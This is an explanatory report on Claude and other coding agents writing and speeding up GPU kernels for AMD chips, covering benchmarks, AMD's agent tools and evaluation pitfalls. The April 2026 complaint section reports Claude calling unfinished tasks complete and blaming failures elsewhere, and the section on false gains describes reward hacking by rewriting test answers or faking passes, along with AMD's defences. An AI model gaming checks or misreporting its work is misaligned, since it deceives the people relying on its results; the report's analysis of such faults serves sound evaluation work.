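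Claude also had plenty of existing code to build on. Shan and colleagues think AMD is in a better position for work by coding agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. When an AMD kernel fails, an agent can read its source, change it and rebuild it. If the kernel seems correct but compiles to slow instructions, the agent can also inspect the compiler. With a closed library, it can only try different inputs and guess.

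Anthropic's own kernels for other chips were probably just as useful. The phrase "wrote or ported" covers two different kinds of work. When Claude ports a kernel, it starts from a version that people (or an earlier Claude) designed for another chip, so it knows exactly what the kernel has to calculate and has one good way of dividing up the work, but it still has to redo the memory access patterns and scheduling for AMD's chips. Writing a kernel from scratch takes more invention. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the kernels were written from scratch and how many were ported.

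Claude could have written "nearly all the kernels" without writing the ones that matter most for speed. Suppose a model uses 100 kernels. Claude writes 97, and the other three are matrix multiplications that AMD's engineers wrote for its library, which take up 70% of the running time. The real division may have been much more favourable to Claude, but a count of kernels doesn't show how much of the running time its code accounts for.

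### Why this is not a result of the collaboration

Brown described the weekend as a test that Anthropic ran before committing to AMD's hardware. AMD wrote on 23 July that the two companies "are launching" their engineering collaboration. The weekend's work was therefore finished before the collaboration began, and AMD's engineers had no part in it. The work was on Anthropic's private software for running Claude. Neither company has reported that it led to any changes in ROCm, so other AMD customers may not have benefited directly.

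This work is much stronger evidence that the collaboration's plans are feasible. Even on the narrow reading, an AI model produced almost all the kernels for a demanding part of inference in about three days, for a type of GPU that Anthropic had only recently started to use. Optimising workloads for Instinct GPUs, the first of the three promises of July 2026, is largely the same kind of work. Improving ROCm differs because changes there have to work for every customer's models and on several generations of chips.

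The next opportunity to repeat this work will come with the MI455X. It has a different instruction set, so Anthropic can't simply reuse the code Claude wrote for the MI355X. Shan and colleagues call the new instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper chips. If that's right, Anthropic's Hopper kernels might be a better starting point than its newer AMD ones. The chip can clearly run large models, since Fierce Network reports that OpenAI had been running GPT-class workloads on Helios racks for three months by the July event. Fierce Network doesn't say how much engineering this took.

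To run its full service on its own Helios racks, Anthropic will need software that handles decode as well as prefill, supports communication among as many as 72 GPUs, and keeps working under customer traffic for months.

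## How do AMD's own engineers use Claude?

AMD's engineers were using Claude months before the company promised to adopt it broadly. In the two best-documented cases from that time, an AMD vice-president made a small GPU driver with Claude and was delighted with it, and an AMD director who no longer trusted Claude with difficult work complained about it.

### A driver for testing, written in Python

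On 4 March 2026 Anush Elangovan, AMD's software vice-president, posted that he had "clauded a userspace driver" for AMD GPUs and "didn't open the editor once". 3DTested's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* (2026) describes the driver as a lightweight test tool. It bypasses ROCm's libraries and runtime and communicates directly with amdgpu, the AMD driver built into Linux. Through amdgpu, it allocates GPU memory, creates a queue, submits a command and waits for the GPU to finish.

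Elangovan wanted the driver for two kinds of test. One puts heavy load on the SDMA engines, the circuits that copy data while the rest of the GPU calculates. The other looks for bugs that appear when GPUs calculate and communicate at the same time, as they do when they share a large model. If such a system hangs, the fault could be in the serving engine, RCCL, the runtime, amdgpu or the chip itself. An engineer can reproduce the pattern of copying and calculating in a short Python program. If that hangs too, the fault is probably in amdgpu or the chip. If it doesn't, the fault is more likely in the layers above, although the different timing might have hidden the bug. Python also lets the engineer change a test and rerun it without compiling a large C++ project.

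The program can't replace AMD's real drivers. It has no compiler, power management or security layers, and it doesn't support the standard interfaces that games use. It still relies on amdgpu for most of the hard work. According to a note in the code, a possible future version would control the chip without amdgpu. That could help when testing new hardware, but programs would lose features such as virtual memory.

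Elangovan's driver isn't good evidence for his claim that agents are "the great equalizer in software", because he knows AMD's software well enough to specify the right tool and to notice if it misbehaves. Claude also had an example to follow, since tinygrad, a small AI framework, already had a similar driver, which Elangovan credited as his inspiration. He didn't say in his post how long the work took or whether the driver had found any bugs. Still, a test tool is a sensible job for an agent, because mistakes in it mostly waste an engineer's time and don't reach customers.

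### The complaint of April 2026

A month later, on 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed an issue in Claude Code's public repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code and bug reports. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her view that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She wrote that it had worked well in January but had since begun to ignore instructions, suggest wrong fixes and call unfinished tasks complete.

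The data came from Ben Vanik, a developer of IREE, an open-source AI model compiler that can target AMD GPUs. He published the full analysis, which Claude carried out and wrote up, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as reading, searching or editing a file or running a program).

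| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows matter most for software like a GPU driver, where a change in one file can break an assumption in another. In the earlier period, Claude usually read the file and looked at related files and tests before making a small edit. By March, it often edited without reading the code first, and sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it.

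Vanik wrote a script to catch abandoned tasks. It searched Claude's closing messages for phrases like "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" and made Claude continue when it found one. This happened 173 times between 8 and 25 March. Claude had blamed a failure on something other than its own changes in 73 of those cases, asked permission to continue in 40, and stopped early in 18. The analysis contrasts this with zero cases before 8 March, but Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script may not have existed in February.

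Vanik and Laurenzo blamed a cut in Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes for itself before it acts. Claude Code had stopped showing this text by mid-March, so Vanik estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in the blocks where he had both. He estimated that the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 600 after 12 March. He suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its GPUs were busy.

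A large change in how Vanik worked confounds the comparison. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he moved to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects. The early period has only about 1,200 edits, compared with 15,000 in the later one. A reader on Hacker News, a technology forum, suggested another possible cause, which was that the code itself might have become too tangled for Claude to work on after Vanik's agents merged 191,000 lines in one weekend. The analysis also has errors that a careful reviewer would have caught. For example, it gives 5 p.m. as the hour with the least reasoning, but its own table has lower figures for 7 p.m. and 9 p.m.

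Even so, the extra sessions can't explain everything, because Claude went from reading 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before Vanik expanded his work. He might have moved from studying the code to writing it, but a change in Claude Code is at least as plausible.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April and copied his answer to Hacker News, in the thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning from the screen without reducing it, but he also named two changes that could have reduced it. On 9 February Anthropic had begun letting the length of the model's reasoning vary by its own setting, and in early March it had lowered the default "effort" setting to medium. Users could undo both changes. Shortly before, Vanik had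 written on the forum that he was already using maximum effort with the first change turned off.

Cherny, posting as bcherny, later reported on five transcripts from another user. He found that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, even though the user had set effort to high. He suggested turning off the feature that let the model choose how much to reason. One user found that this helped a lot, but the person who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. Others were annoyed that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's issue before finishing its investigation.

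Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link between its changes and a shortage of computing power. On 23 April the company published a fuller account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. It had lowered the default effort because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. A bug had then repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Finally, an instruction to keep answers short had cut the score on one coding evaluation by 3%. These dates fit Vanik's logs only partly:

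| Change | In force | Could it explain the decline in the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides how long to reason | From 9 February | Yes, including mid-February, unless Vanik had already turned it off |
| Lower default effort | 4 March – 7 April | Only from March, and not in sessions set to maximum effort |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Only in the last week |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16–20 April | No, the logs had ended |

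Anthropic's list of causes does not include the only change that fits the first drop. Laurenzo was therefore probably right that something had got worse, but neither she nor Anthropic showed what caused most of the decline in these logs.

Anthropic reversed the three changes and promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more widely, release risky ones gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change and the related code to its models, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

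Laurenzo had already told Anthropic that her team had moved to another provider, according to rentierdigital, a technology blog that cites The Register. The blog says "AMD switched providers", but she was writing about only one team. It's unclear whether that team came back before July. The episode exposed a risk for AMD in depending on another company's agent, because a change the supplier makes to a setting can reduce AMD engineers' output. The July announcement doesn't mention any promise to AMD to keep such settings stable.

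### A tenfold goal without a baseline

AMD's most detailed statement since the deal is *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026), a 13 August post by its chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster. He wrote it after interviewing Cherny for AMD's podcast. Papermaster wrote that AMD now uses agents for software, firmware and parts of chip design, and aims to use them "to help drive a tenfold improvement in engineering productivity over time".

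Papermaster gave one example, in which an agent workflow took a day to resolve a "highly complex chip-design issue" that AMD had been investigating for weeks. He didn't name the model, so it may not have been Claude, and he didn't describe the fault or explain how engineers confirmed the fix. The engineers may have ruled out most of the possible causes during those weeks and given the agent their notes. One success is also hard to judge without knowing how many other difficult faults AMD's agents failed to solve.

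The example is plausible, though, because finding faults in a chip design involves a lot of sorting. In AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (April 2026), AMD's Alex Starr explained that engineers test a design with up to millions of simulations, which can turn up thousands of problems. Many have the same cause, so someone has to group them and decide which to look at first, and AMD uses agents to help. If an agent groups two failures wrongly, engineers lose some time, but the usual checks still apply before AMD manufactures anything. Starr added that some teams were adopting agents much faster than others.

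Papermaster gave no date for the tenfold goal, no definition of productivity and no starting figure. Taken literally, the goal is far more demanding than writing code ten times faster. An engineer might spend 40% of the week writing and fixing code, and the rest on design, reviews and meetings. If Claude made the coding ten times faster, the same work would take 64% of the week, so productivity would rise about 1.6 times. Even if coding took no time at all, productivity would rise only about 1.7 times. To reach ten, AMD would also have to cut nearly all the time spent on other work. Papermaster seems to recognise this, since he wrote that AMD would need to change its workflows, its data and its culture, and that ideas and decisions were becoming the bottleneck.

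The choice of measure could make the goal look close or very distant. Lines of code would be a bad measure, since Vanik's agents produced 191,000 in a weekend and he was in serious trouble with the same project a few weeks later. Accepted changes would be little better, because an agent can split one job into ten. For ROCm, AMD could measure how many hours engineers spend on a typical bug, from the first confirmed report to a fix that customers can install, and how often it has to withdraw a fix. It could then randomly assign similar bugs to engineers with and without agents. This would separate the effect of the agents from that of new staff or better tests, though engineers might resent having to work without them. The baseline should come from before AMD's engineers started using agents, which means 2025 or earlier for some teams.

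Papermaster said that agents don't yet suit processes with scattered data or those that nobody has clearly documented, and that AI often exposes such problems without solving them. This could describe much of the work on a new GPU, where an engineer may know from experience that a certain sequence of commands makes the chip hang but has never written it down. AMD is trying to record such knowledge in workflows that agents can reuse.

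### Traces of Claude in public code

Outsiders can't inspect AMD's chip designs, but they can read most of ROCm's code, some of which credits Claude. In January 2026, ScottTodd (2026) proposed a change to the repository from which AMD builds ROCm. It would replace scattered code that works out where the build system stores its packages and logs. One of the commits, or recorded changes, includes the lines "Generated with Claude Code" and "Co-Authored-By: Claude". This is useful maintenance, but much simpler than writing a fast attention kernel.

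By April the same repository, ROCm's *TheRock*, also contained an instruction file for Claude Code. The file explains how to build and test one component without rebuilding everything, and which style rules to follow. It also warns that one script deletes uncommitted work. Developers rarely maintain a file like this for a tool they have tried only once, so its presence suggests regular use.

Similar credits appear in amdgpu. In mid-2026 an AMD engineer fixed a function that prints messages from a video copy-protection system. A very large message could have made a size calculation overflow, causing the function to write past the end of its memory. The engineer credited Claude Opus 4.8, used through GitHub's Copilot, and a colleague reviewed the fix. AMD also accepted a fix from an outside contributor who credited Claude Opus 4.7 and admitted not having retested the repaired driver. Some of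 the credits to Claude in AMD's code therefore come from people who don't work for AMD.

Such credits show that someone used Claude on a particular change and what kind of work it was, but they can't show how much of AMD's code Claude writes. Users can switch off the line that Claude Code adds, and the same line may appear whether Claude wrote a module alone or only corrected a typo. A rise in credited commits after July 2026 might only mean that more engineers had left the line on. The credits also don't show how long the work would have taken without Claude.

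AMD's *Contributing*, the guide for contributors to ROCm's command-line tool, requires tests for new behaviour and a signed statement from the contributor, but has no rule on AI-written code. A developer can therefore submit Claude's work on the tool without mentioning Claude, as long as a person signs the statement.

The LLVM project, on which AMD bases its compiler, is stricter. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* bans agents that act in its public spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. AMD can set its own rules for its branch of the compiler, but an AMD engineer has to review and understand any code Claude wrote before submitting it to LLVM.

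## How does an AI agent speed up GPU code, and how is the gain checked?

Speeding up a GPU kernel suits a coding agent better than most engineering jobs because a computer can score each attempt. The agent changes the code, a test compares the output with known answers, and a timer measures whether the code runs faster. AMD has published tools that run this loop automatically, and researchers at AMD and Alibaba have measured how well Claude and other models do at it. Agents can often make a single kernel several times faster, but the model that uses the kernel usually speeds up much less. Some of the largest kernel speedups come from slow original code or incomplete tests.

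### The loop, step by step

The work begins with a profile, a recording of which kernels ran during a real job and how long each took. A slow kernel isn't always a bad one, since it may simply have a lot to do. An engineer or agent therefore compares its time with the shortest time the hardware would allow, known as the roofline. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, calculate this limit as

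*T* = max(*F* / *P*, *M* / *B*)

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the chip's peak speed, *M* the number of bytes to move and *B* the speed of the memory. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 137 billion operations. At the MI300X's advertised 1,307 trillion a second, that is 0.105 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices once, at two bytes per number and 5.3 trillion bytes a second, takes only 0.019 milliseconds. Arithmetic sets the limit here, and a kernel that needs 0.21 milliseconds can at best become twice as fast. If the first matrix has a single row, as in decode for one user, the arithmetic takes almost no time and reading the second matrix takes about 0.006 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic would then be useless, and the agent should look at how the kernel reads memory.

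*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from AMD, includes a shortened log of Claude Code working on a kernel from vLLM. The kernel multiplies each token by the weights of the "expert" sub-networks that the model has chosen for it. Claude read the code, compiled it, ran its five tests and timed it, getting 0.342 milliseconds on the first test and 1.205 on the second. It then changed two tile sizes and the way the kernel adds up its results.

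The new version compiled, but one test gave an answer outside the permitted error. Claude undid one of the tile changes and adjusted the masking, the code that stops a tile from reading past the edge of a matrix. All five tests then passed, and the two times fell to 0.298 and 0.987 milliseconds. Next, Claude tried loading data before the kernel needed it, but the tiles no longer fitted into the compute unit's fast memory, so the compiler rejected the code. Smaller tiles solved that and brought a further 5% gain. When Claude had finished, a separate program compiled, tested and timed the kernel again. On average, the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast as the original.

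An experienced kernel writer would probably have tried the same things. But a failed attempt takes the agent only a few minutes of computer time, so it can also try ideas that an engineer with a deadline would skip.

### What AMD's tools add

AMD announced ROCm.AI in July 2026, and StorageReview reported its general release with ROCm 10 the following month. Its three main parts are the ROCm CLI, which installs and runs AI software from the command line; AMD Skills, which gives agents written guidance; and Hyperloom, which speeds up whole workloads. None is exclusive to Claude. According to ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai*, AMD's Vamsi Boppana said the company wanted to turn popular coding agents into "Rocm superusers".

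The guidance in AMD Skills covers installing, migrating, debugging and optimising software on AMD chips. An agent needs this guidance because most of the GPU code it learned from was written for Nvidia. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AMDKernelVault* that even code translated automatically from CUDA into HIP may keep settings that suited an Nvidia chip. A note that threads run in groups of 64 on the MI355X could save an agent several failed attempts. But AMD's announcement has no comparison of the same agent with and without Skills. AMD's claim of 3.3 times faster inference compares whole versions of its software, so it can't show how much the guidance contributes.

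GEAK (short for "Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels") optimizes the kernels. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes its third version, which handles HIP, Triton and FlyDSL, a newer AMD kernel language. Given a kernel in a large codebase, GEAK finds the related files and looks for existing tests, or writes some if there are none. It then sets fixed rules for judging correctness and speed before any agent starts work, and measures the original kernel. Several agents try different ideas in separate copies of the code. Each produces a patch (a file listing its changes), and the best patch that passes becomes the starting point for the next round. GEAK also records failed ideas so that later agents don't repeat them.

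In one of AMD's examples, a kernel multiplies matrices in which blocks of 4-bit numbers share a scale that is always a power of two. The original code calculated each scale with a logarithm, which is slow. Computers store an ordinary number as a power of two and a fraction, so GEAK's version reads the power directly from the stored bits. With this and some other changes, the kernel ran 1.95 times as fast on an MI300X, averaged over 55 settings.

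The other example groups points from a laser scanner into boxes. In the original, one thread went through all the points for a box in order. GEAK split them among many threads, with a reported 14.5-fold speedup. The new code may behave slightly differently. Each box holds a limited number of points, and the old version always kept the first ones. In the code AMD published, the threads add points in no fixed order, so when a box overflows, the points it keeps can change from run to run. This may be harmless for a model that needs only a sample of the points. A test would not detect the difference if none of its boxes overflowed.

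AMD's *Hyperloom* describes a system of the same name that combines several programs to speed up the whole job of serving a model. Magpie runs the workload and records it. TraceLens turns the recording into a ranked list of bottlenecks, with roofline estimates. GEAK then works on individual kernels while Arbor, another agent, searches for improvements to the whole workload. Hyperloom scores possible actions by their expected gain and the resources they need. A user starts the process from Claude Code, Cursor or Codex with a request such as "Optimize Minimax M3 MXFP8 with Hyperloom". According to Shan and colleagues, a change counts only if a direct comparison shows that the complete workload runs faster with it. AMD says Hyperloom cuts weeks of work to hours. The version described in July supported the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X but not the MI455X.

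AMD keeps AgentKernelArena separate from this loop and uses it to compare agents. Each agent works in its own copy of the code with the same task, instructions and time limit, and one program scores them all.

AMD is also trying to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI for this work. Liu and colleagues collected 62,153 HIP kernels and 39,893 Triton kernels that had passed tests on AMD GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote many of the HIP kernels. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open model, on the collection. The trained model can do every job in a GEAK-style loop on a company's own AMD machines. It wrote a correct HIP kernel on the first try in 34% of cases, more than any other model in the comparison.

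### How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole workload

Suppose a kernel takes a fraction *f* of a job's total time and an agent makes it *s* times as fast. If nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Amdahl's law limits how much a faster kernel can speed up the whole job. If a kernel takes 30% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the job runs 1 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as fast. If the kernel becomes ten times as fast, the job runs about 1.37 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the job would run only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

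An agent should therefore start with the kernels that take the most time. Yang and colleagues identified these in Alibaba's data centres, using 1,303 recordings of about 20 models in service. Five of 30 operations accounted for about 64% of the GPU time in their weighted measure, and one kind of attention alone took 36%. Doubling the speed of that attention kernel would make the average job about 1.22 times as fast, and doubling the speed of all five would make it 1.47 times as fast. RMS normalisation, the example in AMD's tutorial for AgentKernelArena, took 2.5%, so even an infinitely fast version would speed up the job by less than 3%.

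The formula can also be worked backwards to test published claims. AMD reports that a GEAK-optimised attention kernel raised the throughput of DeepSeek V4 by 2.10 times on the MI355X. The original kernel must therefore have taken at least 52% of the time. That is possible, but it suggests that the kernel was a poor fit for a new model, like the generic kernel that slowed down Qwen3-235B in vLLM. AMD also measured the gain at only one setting, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000 and 32 requests at a time. With other lengths, attention would take a different share of the time and the gain would change. GEAK's work on attention for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave a gain of 8–10%, which is more typical for a workload that engineers had already tuned.

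In GEAK's notes on its own work, Shan and colleagues found a gain of about 21.8% for a complete workload on the MI355X. It came from rewriting some of the matrix multiplications used in decode, which must have taken at least 18% of the running time before the change. In the same notes, attempts to speed up the multiplications for groups of experts stalled at a speedup of about 1.1 times. If those multiplications took 40% of a job's running time, the whole job would gain less than 4%.

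At its July event, AMD also showed Hyperloom raising token throughput by 38%. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* calls this an internal demonstration and gives no model, chip or baseline. It adds that every headline benchmark at the event came from AMD's own laboratories. A 38% gain is believable for an untuned workload, but it can't be compared with the 21.8% figure because either one could have come from an easier job.

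### How Claude and other agents score

Most of the published tests cover single kernels. Their results vary widely, largely because of the code that the agents started from:

| Test | Chip | Starting point | Agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 HIP kernels (Younesian and colleagues, May) | MI300X | HIP code written with AI help | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3.31× (mean 6.69×) |
| 148 Triton kernels (same) | MI300X | Existing Triton kernels, mostly from vLLM | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 1.30× (mean 2.11×) |
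| 24 PyTorch modules rewritten in HIP (same) | MI300X | PyTorch without compilation | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 4.53× (mean 6.70×) |
| 16 HIP kernels (AMD) | MI355X | Original kernels | GEAK v3 | 3.02× |
| 17 Triton kernels (same) | MI355X | Original kernels | GEAK v3 | 2.22× |
| 12 FlyDSL kernels (same) | MI355X | Original kernels | GEAK v3 | 1.06× |
| 4 tasks in AMD's rocPRIM library (Younesian and colleagues, July) | MI300X | Production code | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | mean 1.15× |
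| 30 operations from Alibaba's servers (Yang and colleagues) | Not named | Production kernels | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | median 0.99× |

Speedups without a label are geometric means, because an ordinary mean gives a few huge gains too much influence. If an agent makes one kernel nine times as fast and leaves another unchanged, the ordinary mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3. Claude's mean speedup on the 148 Triton kernels was 2.11, yet fewer than one kernel in ten became at least twice as fast.

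Much of the remaining difference in speedup comes from how well the original code was tuned. For the 24 HIP kernels, AMD's researchers had a language model help write the originals from PyTorch code, then reviewed them by hand. Such code leaves plenty of room for improvement. The PyTorch modules ran one operation at a time, which is slow because each operation writes its result to main memory for the next one to read. rocPRIM is a library of basic operations, such as sorting, that AMD has tuned for years, and even GEAK's average speedup there was only 1.20 times. ROCm contains both kinds of code. In its best-tuned libraries, a gain of 10 or 20% would be a good result for an agent, while a neglected kernel for a new model might be made several times faster.

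On the HIP kernels, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the best result of eight combinations of agent and model, ahead of Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, which achieved a 2.28-times speedup. On the Triton kernels, it was about level with Cursor running Opus 4.7, which had a geometric mean speedup of 1.31 times. Claude Code produced the most text, about 50,000 tokens per Triton task compared with 14,000 for Codex, so part of its lead may come from working longer. Every agent had an hour per task and instructions to produce up to three versions.

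The comparison between GEAK and Claude Code needs care because both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in AMD's July test of 44 tasks. On 20 HIP kernels, GEAK's average speedup was 9.04x and Claude Code's was 6.08x. Their medians were almost identical, at 3.03x and 3.05x, so GEAK's higher average came from a few very large gains. On 20 Triton kernels, GEAK's median speedup was 1.31x, compared with 1.04x for Claude Code, which is better evidence that GEAK's parallel search helps. AMD's researchers ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking because the test set was small.

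### A harder test with production code

Alibaba's benchmark is the most useful of these for judging whether agents can replace code that a company already relies on. Its 440 test cases use matrix sizes from real servers. Yang and colleagues don't name the chip, but it was very probably an AMD GPU, since it wasn't Nvidia's and it ran AMD's AITER kernels. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, which they would have seen little of in training.

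Opus 4.7 got 92.0% of the cases right, the best of six models, and its typical correct kernel ran at 0.99 times the speed of the one in production. But when the results are weighted by how much time each operation takes on Alibaba's servers, Opus 4.7 reached only 5.9% of the roofline, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.5. Claude's kernels did respectably on operations limited by memory, with a median of about 21% of the roofline, but reached less than 1% on those limited by arithmetic. The heaviest operations depend on keeping the chip's matrix circuits busy, which requires careful timing of many overlapping steps.

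The same researchers improved the loop by building an agent that must profile the kernel before every change, alter only one kind of thing at a time, and consult a library of 298 example kernels and 244 documents. If it runs out of ideas, a fresh agent continues from the best code without seeing all the failed attempts. On three operations, this raised the speed of Opus 4.7's kernels from 0.04, 0.78 and 0.71 times that of the production kernel to 1.31, 1.17 and 1.27 times.

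This is strong evidence that Claude can beat expert code on AMD's kind of hardware when it has good information. But the test was small, with one matrix size per operation and one timed run each. For the first operation, the library contained AMD's own FlyDSL kernel for the same calculation, and at least one model began by adapting it. For the second, the production kernel had to handle many sizes and reached only 36% of the roofline on the tested size, which is awkward for the chip. An agent can beat a general kernel like this by specialising for one size. The specialised kernel is a real gain for a company that runs the same model all day, but it doesn't replace the general one.

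All these tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

### Cheating and other false gains

An agent told to raise a score may do so without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In kernel work, the simplest method is to change the test. If the agent can edit the file that holds the correct answers, it can rewrite them to match its broken kernel. It can also make the program print "PASS" regardless of the result. Another method is to call a fast library that AMD has already tuned and present it as a newly written kernel.

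Shan and colleagues found defences against all three in AMD's code. GEAK has a mode that discards an agent's changes to the test files. Apex, a related AMD tool that prepares records of agents' work for training, checks for hard-coded passes and has a list of forbidden libraries, including hipBLASLt. The analysts concluded that writing a kernel is now easier than trusting the measurement of it. Some false results came from GEAK itself, which at one point timed the original kernel instead of the agent's patch. A broken patch could then pass every test, because the test never ran it, and a good patch would show no gain.

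A customer who wants a faster model should be happy if the agent replaces a slow kernel with a good one from a library such as hipBLASLt, but that doesn't show that the agent can write kernels. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents relied on libraries by recording the share of running time spent in the agent's own FlyDSL code. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8% of cases right, but only 43.8% of the running time was in its own code because it often passed by calling PyTorch or AITER. For Opus 4.7 the share was 78.5%, the highest of the six models, so Claude's score on this benchmark mostly reflects kernels that it wrote.

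Even without cheating, an agent can write a kernel that passes its tests and fails later. Claude made one kernel, which calculates a training error, 28.9 times as fast by assuming that the data would never have more than 32 channels, which was true of every test it could see. When Younesian and colleagues tried sizes that the agents hadn't seen, the kernel stopped with an error at 37 channels. Such failures were rare when agents improved existing HIP code. When they wrote HIP from scratch, between 10% and 40% of the kernels that should have handled the new sizes failed, depending on the agent. Wrong results are harder to notice than a kernel that stops with an error. In Alibaba's tests, 257 of 683 failures were kernels that ran normally but returned the wrong numbers.

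### The buffer that nobody cleared

A fault in AITER shows how such an error can reach users. In a model with experts, several experts process each token and a kernel adds up their results in a buffer, a reserved area of memory. The buffer has to start at zero, but in AITER's kernel for 4-bit numbers it didn't, so the sum could include values left over from an earlier calculation. If two experts produce 2 and 3 and the leftover value is 7, the kernel returns 12 instead of 5.

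Shan and colleagues report that a kernel fault made DeepSeek-R1 write fluent but wrong answers without crashing the program. The model scored 0 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The fault appeared only when the system was handling few requests at once, and AMD patched the kernel in June 2026. A separate fault had ruined the same model's scores until March.

The analysts don't report whether a person or an agent wrote the kernel, and either could have made the mistake. It is a particular problem for an automatic loop, because an agent that deletes the buffer-clearing step gets a slightly faster kernel, and the answers stay correct if the memory happens to contain zeros during the test.

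A smaller fault was still open in late July. The model scored about 80% when handling exactly 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at every other level tested, so testing only at 32 and 128 requests would have missed the fault. AMD attributed it to rare rounding problems in the kernels that handle low-precision numbers and declined to prioritize the fix.

### What a sound check needs

The agent shouldn't be able to change the scoring. The evaluator should take only the kernel from the agent's workspace, then compile and test it with its own copies of the tests and correct answers. Yang and colleagues worked this way and also hid the production kernel's name and speed, so that an agent couldn't look up the answer or aim for a known target. Some test sizes should stay hidden too, including odd ones such as 37 or 4,003 and the sizes that real users produce.

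The evaluator also needs a sensible limit on rounding differences. Tests usually accept an answer that differs from the correct value by up to a fixed amount plus a percentage of that value. For a correct value of 100, the default limits that Liu and colleagues set for HIP would allow a difference of about 0.01, while those of Yang and colleagues would allow about 5. Low-precision formats need wider limits, but a limit that wide could let a small, systematic mistake through. To catch faults like the one in AITER, the evaluator could fill the GPU's memory with junk before each run, so that a kernel relying on leftover zeros would fail at once.

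Timing measurements can also be misleading. The MI300X has a 256-megabyte cache, a store of recently used data, which could hold all three matrices from the earlier example. A kernel that repeats the same multiplication 100 times may find its data there, whereas in a real model other kernels would have pushed much of it out. Yang and colleagues clear one level of cache before each run and check that the chip's clock speed is fixed.

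Small gains can also be due to chance. Suppose timings vary by about 2% from run to run and an agent tries 20 changes that do nothing. On average, the best of them will look almost 4% faster. If the agent keeps it and repeats the process for five rounds, the log could show a gain of about 20% that doesn't exist. To correct for this, the evaluator only has to time the winner and the original again, in alternating order, and use the new figures.

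After that, the whole model has to run with the new kernel. Engineers should compare its answers with the old version's at several levels of traffic, because both AITER faults depended on the number of requests. A benchmark score alone can miss small losses in accuracy. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a model that usually gets 94% can score a point higher or lower by chance. A drop to 80% would be obvious, but a loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the probabilities the two versions give to each next token is a more sensitive test.

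The speed test should use realistic requests as well. Hyperloom takes its targets from InferenceX, where the older tests use random prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. In SemiAnalysis's records of its own staff using coding agents, the median request had 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens. An agent could greatly improve results on the older tests while doing little for customers who send requests like these. SemiAnalysis has since added tests based on those records.

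Running all these checks on every idea would take too long, so a good loop runs the quickest ones first. Out of 100 candidate kernels, perhaps 60 would compile and give correct answers in isolation, and 10 of those might be faster. Only those 10 need hours on a full server. But each agent still needs its own GPUs, and an engineer may have dozens of agents running at once.

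## Has AMD's software improved faster because of Claude?

ROCm improved quickly in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to Claude. Most of the large gains on public benchmarks came before the collaboration began on 22 July, and neither company has published a comparison that separates Claude's code from other changes. Coding agents did help in a few traceable cases, though the clearest involve patches from SemiAnalysis, which uses both Claude Code and Codex.

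### AMD's claim of 3.3 times faster inference

When AMD introduced ROCm.AI in July, it claimed that inference had become 3.3 times as fast on average, and training 2.4 times as fast, as with ROCm 7 on the same hardware. It credited "AI-driven optimization of kernels, memory management and scheduling". Its footnotes describe something broader. AMD's performance laboratory compared whole sets of old and new software on MI355X GPUs, using three models for inference:

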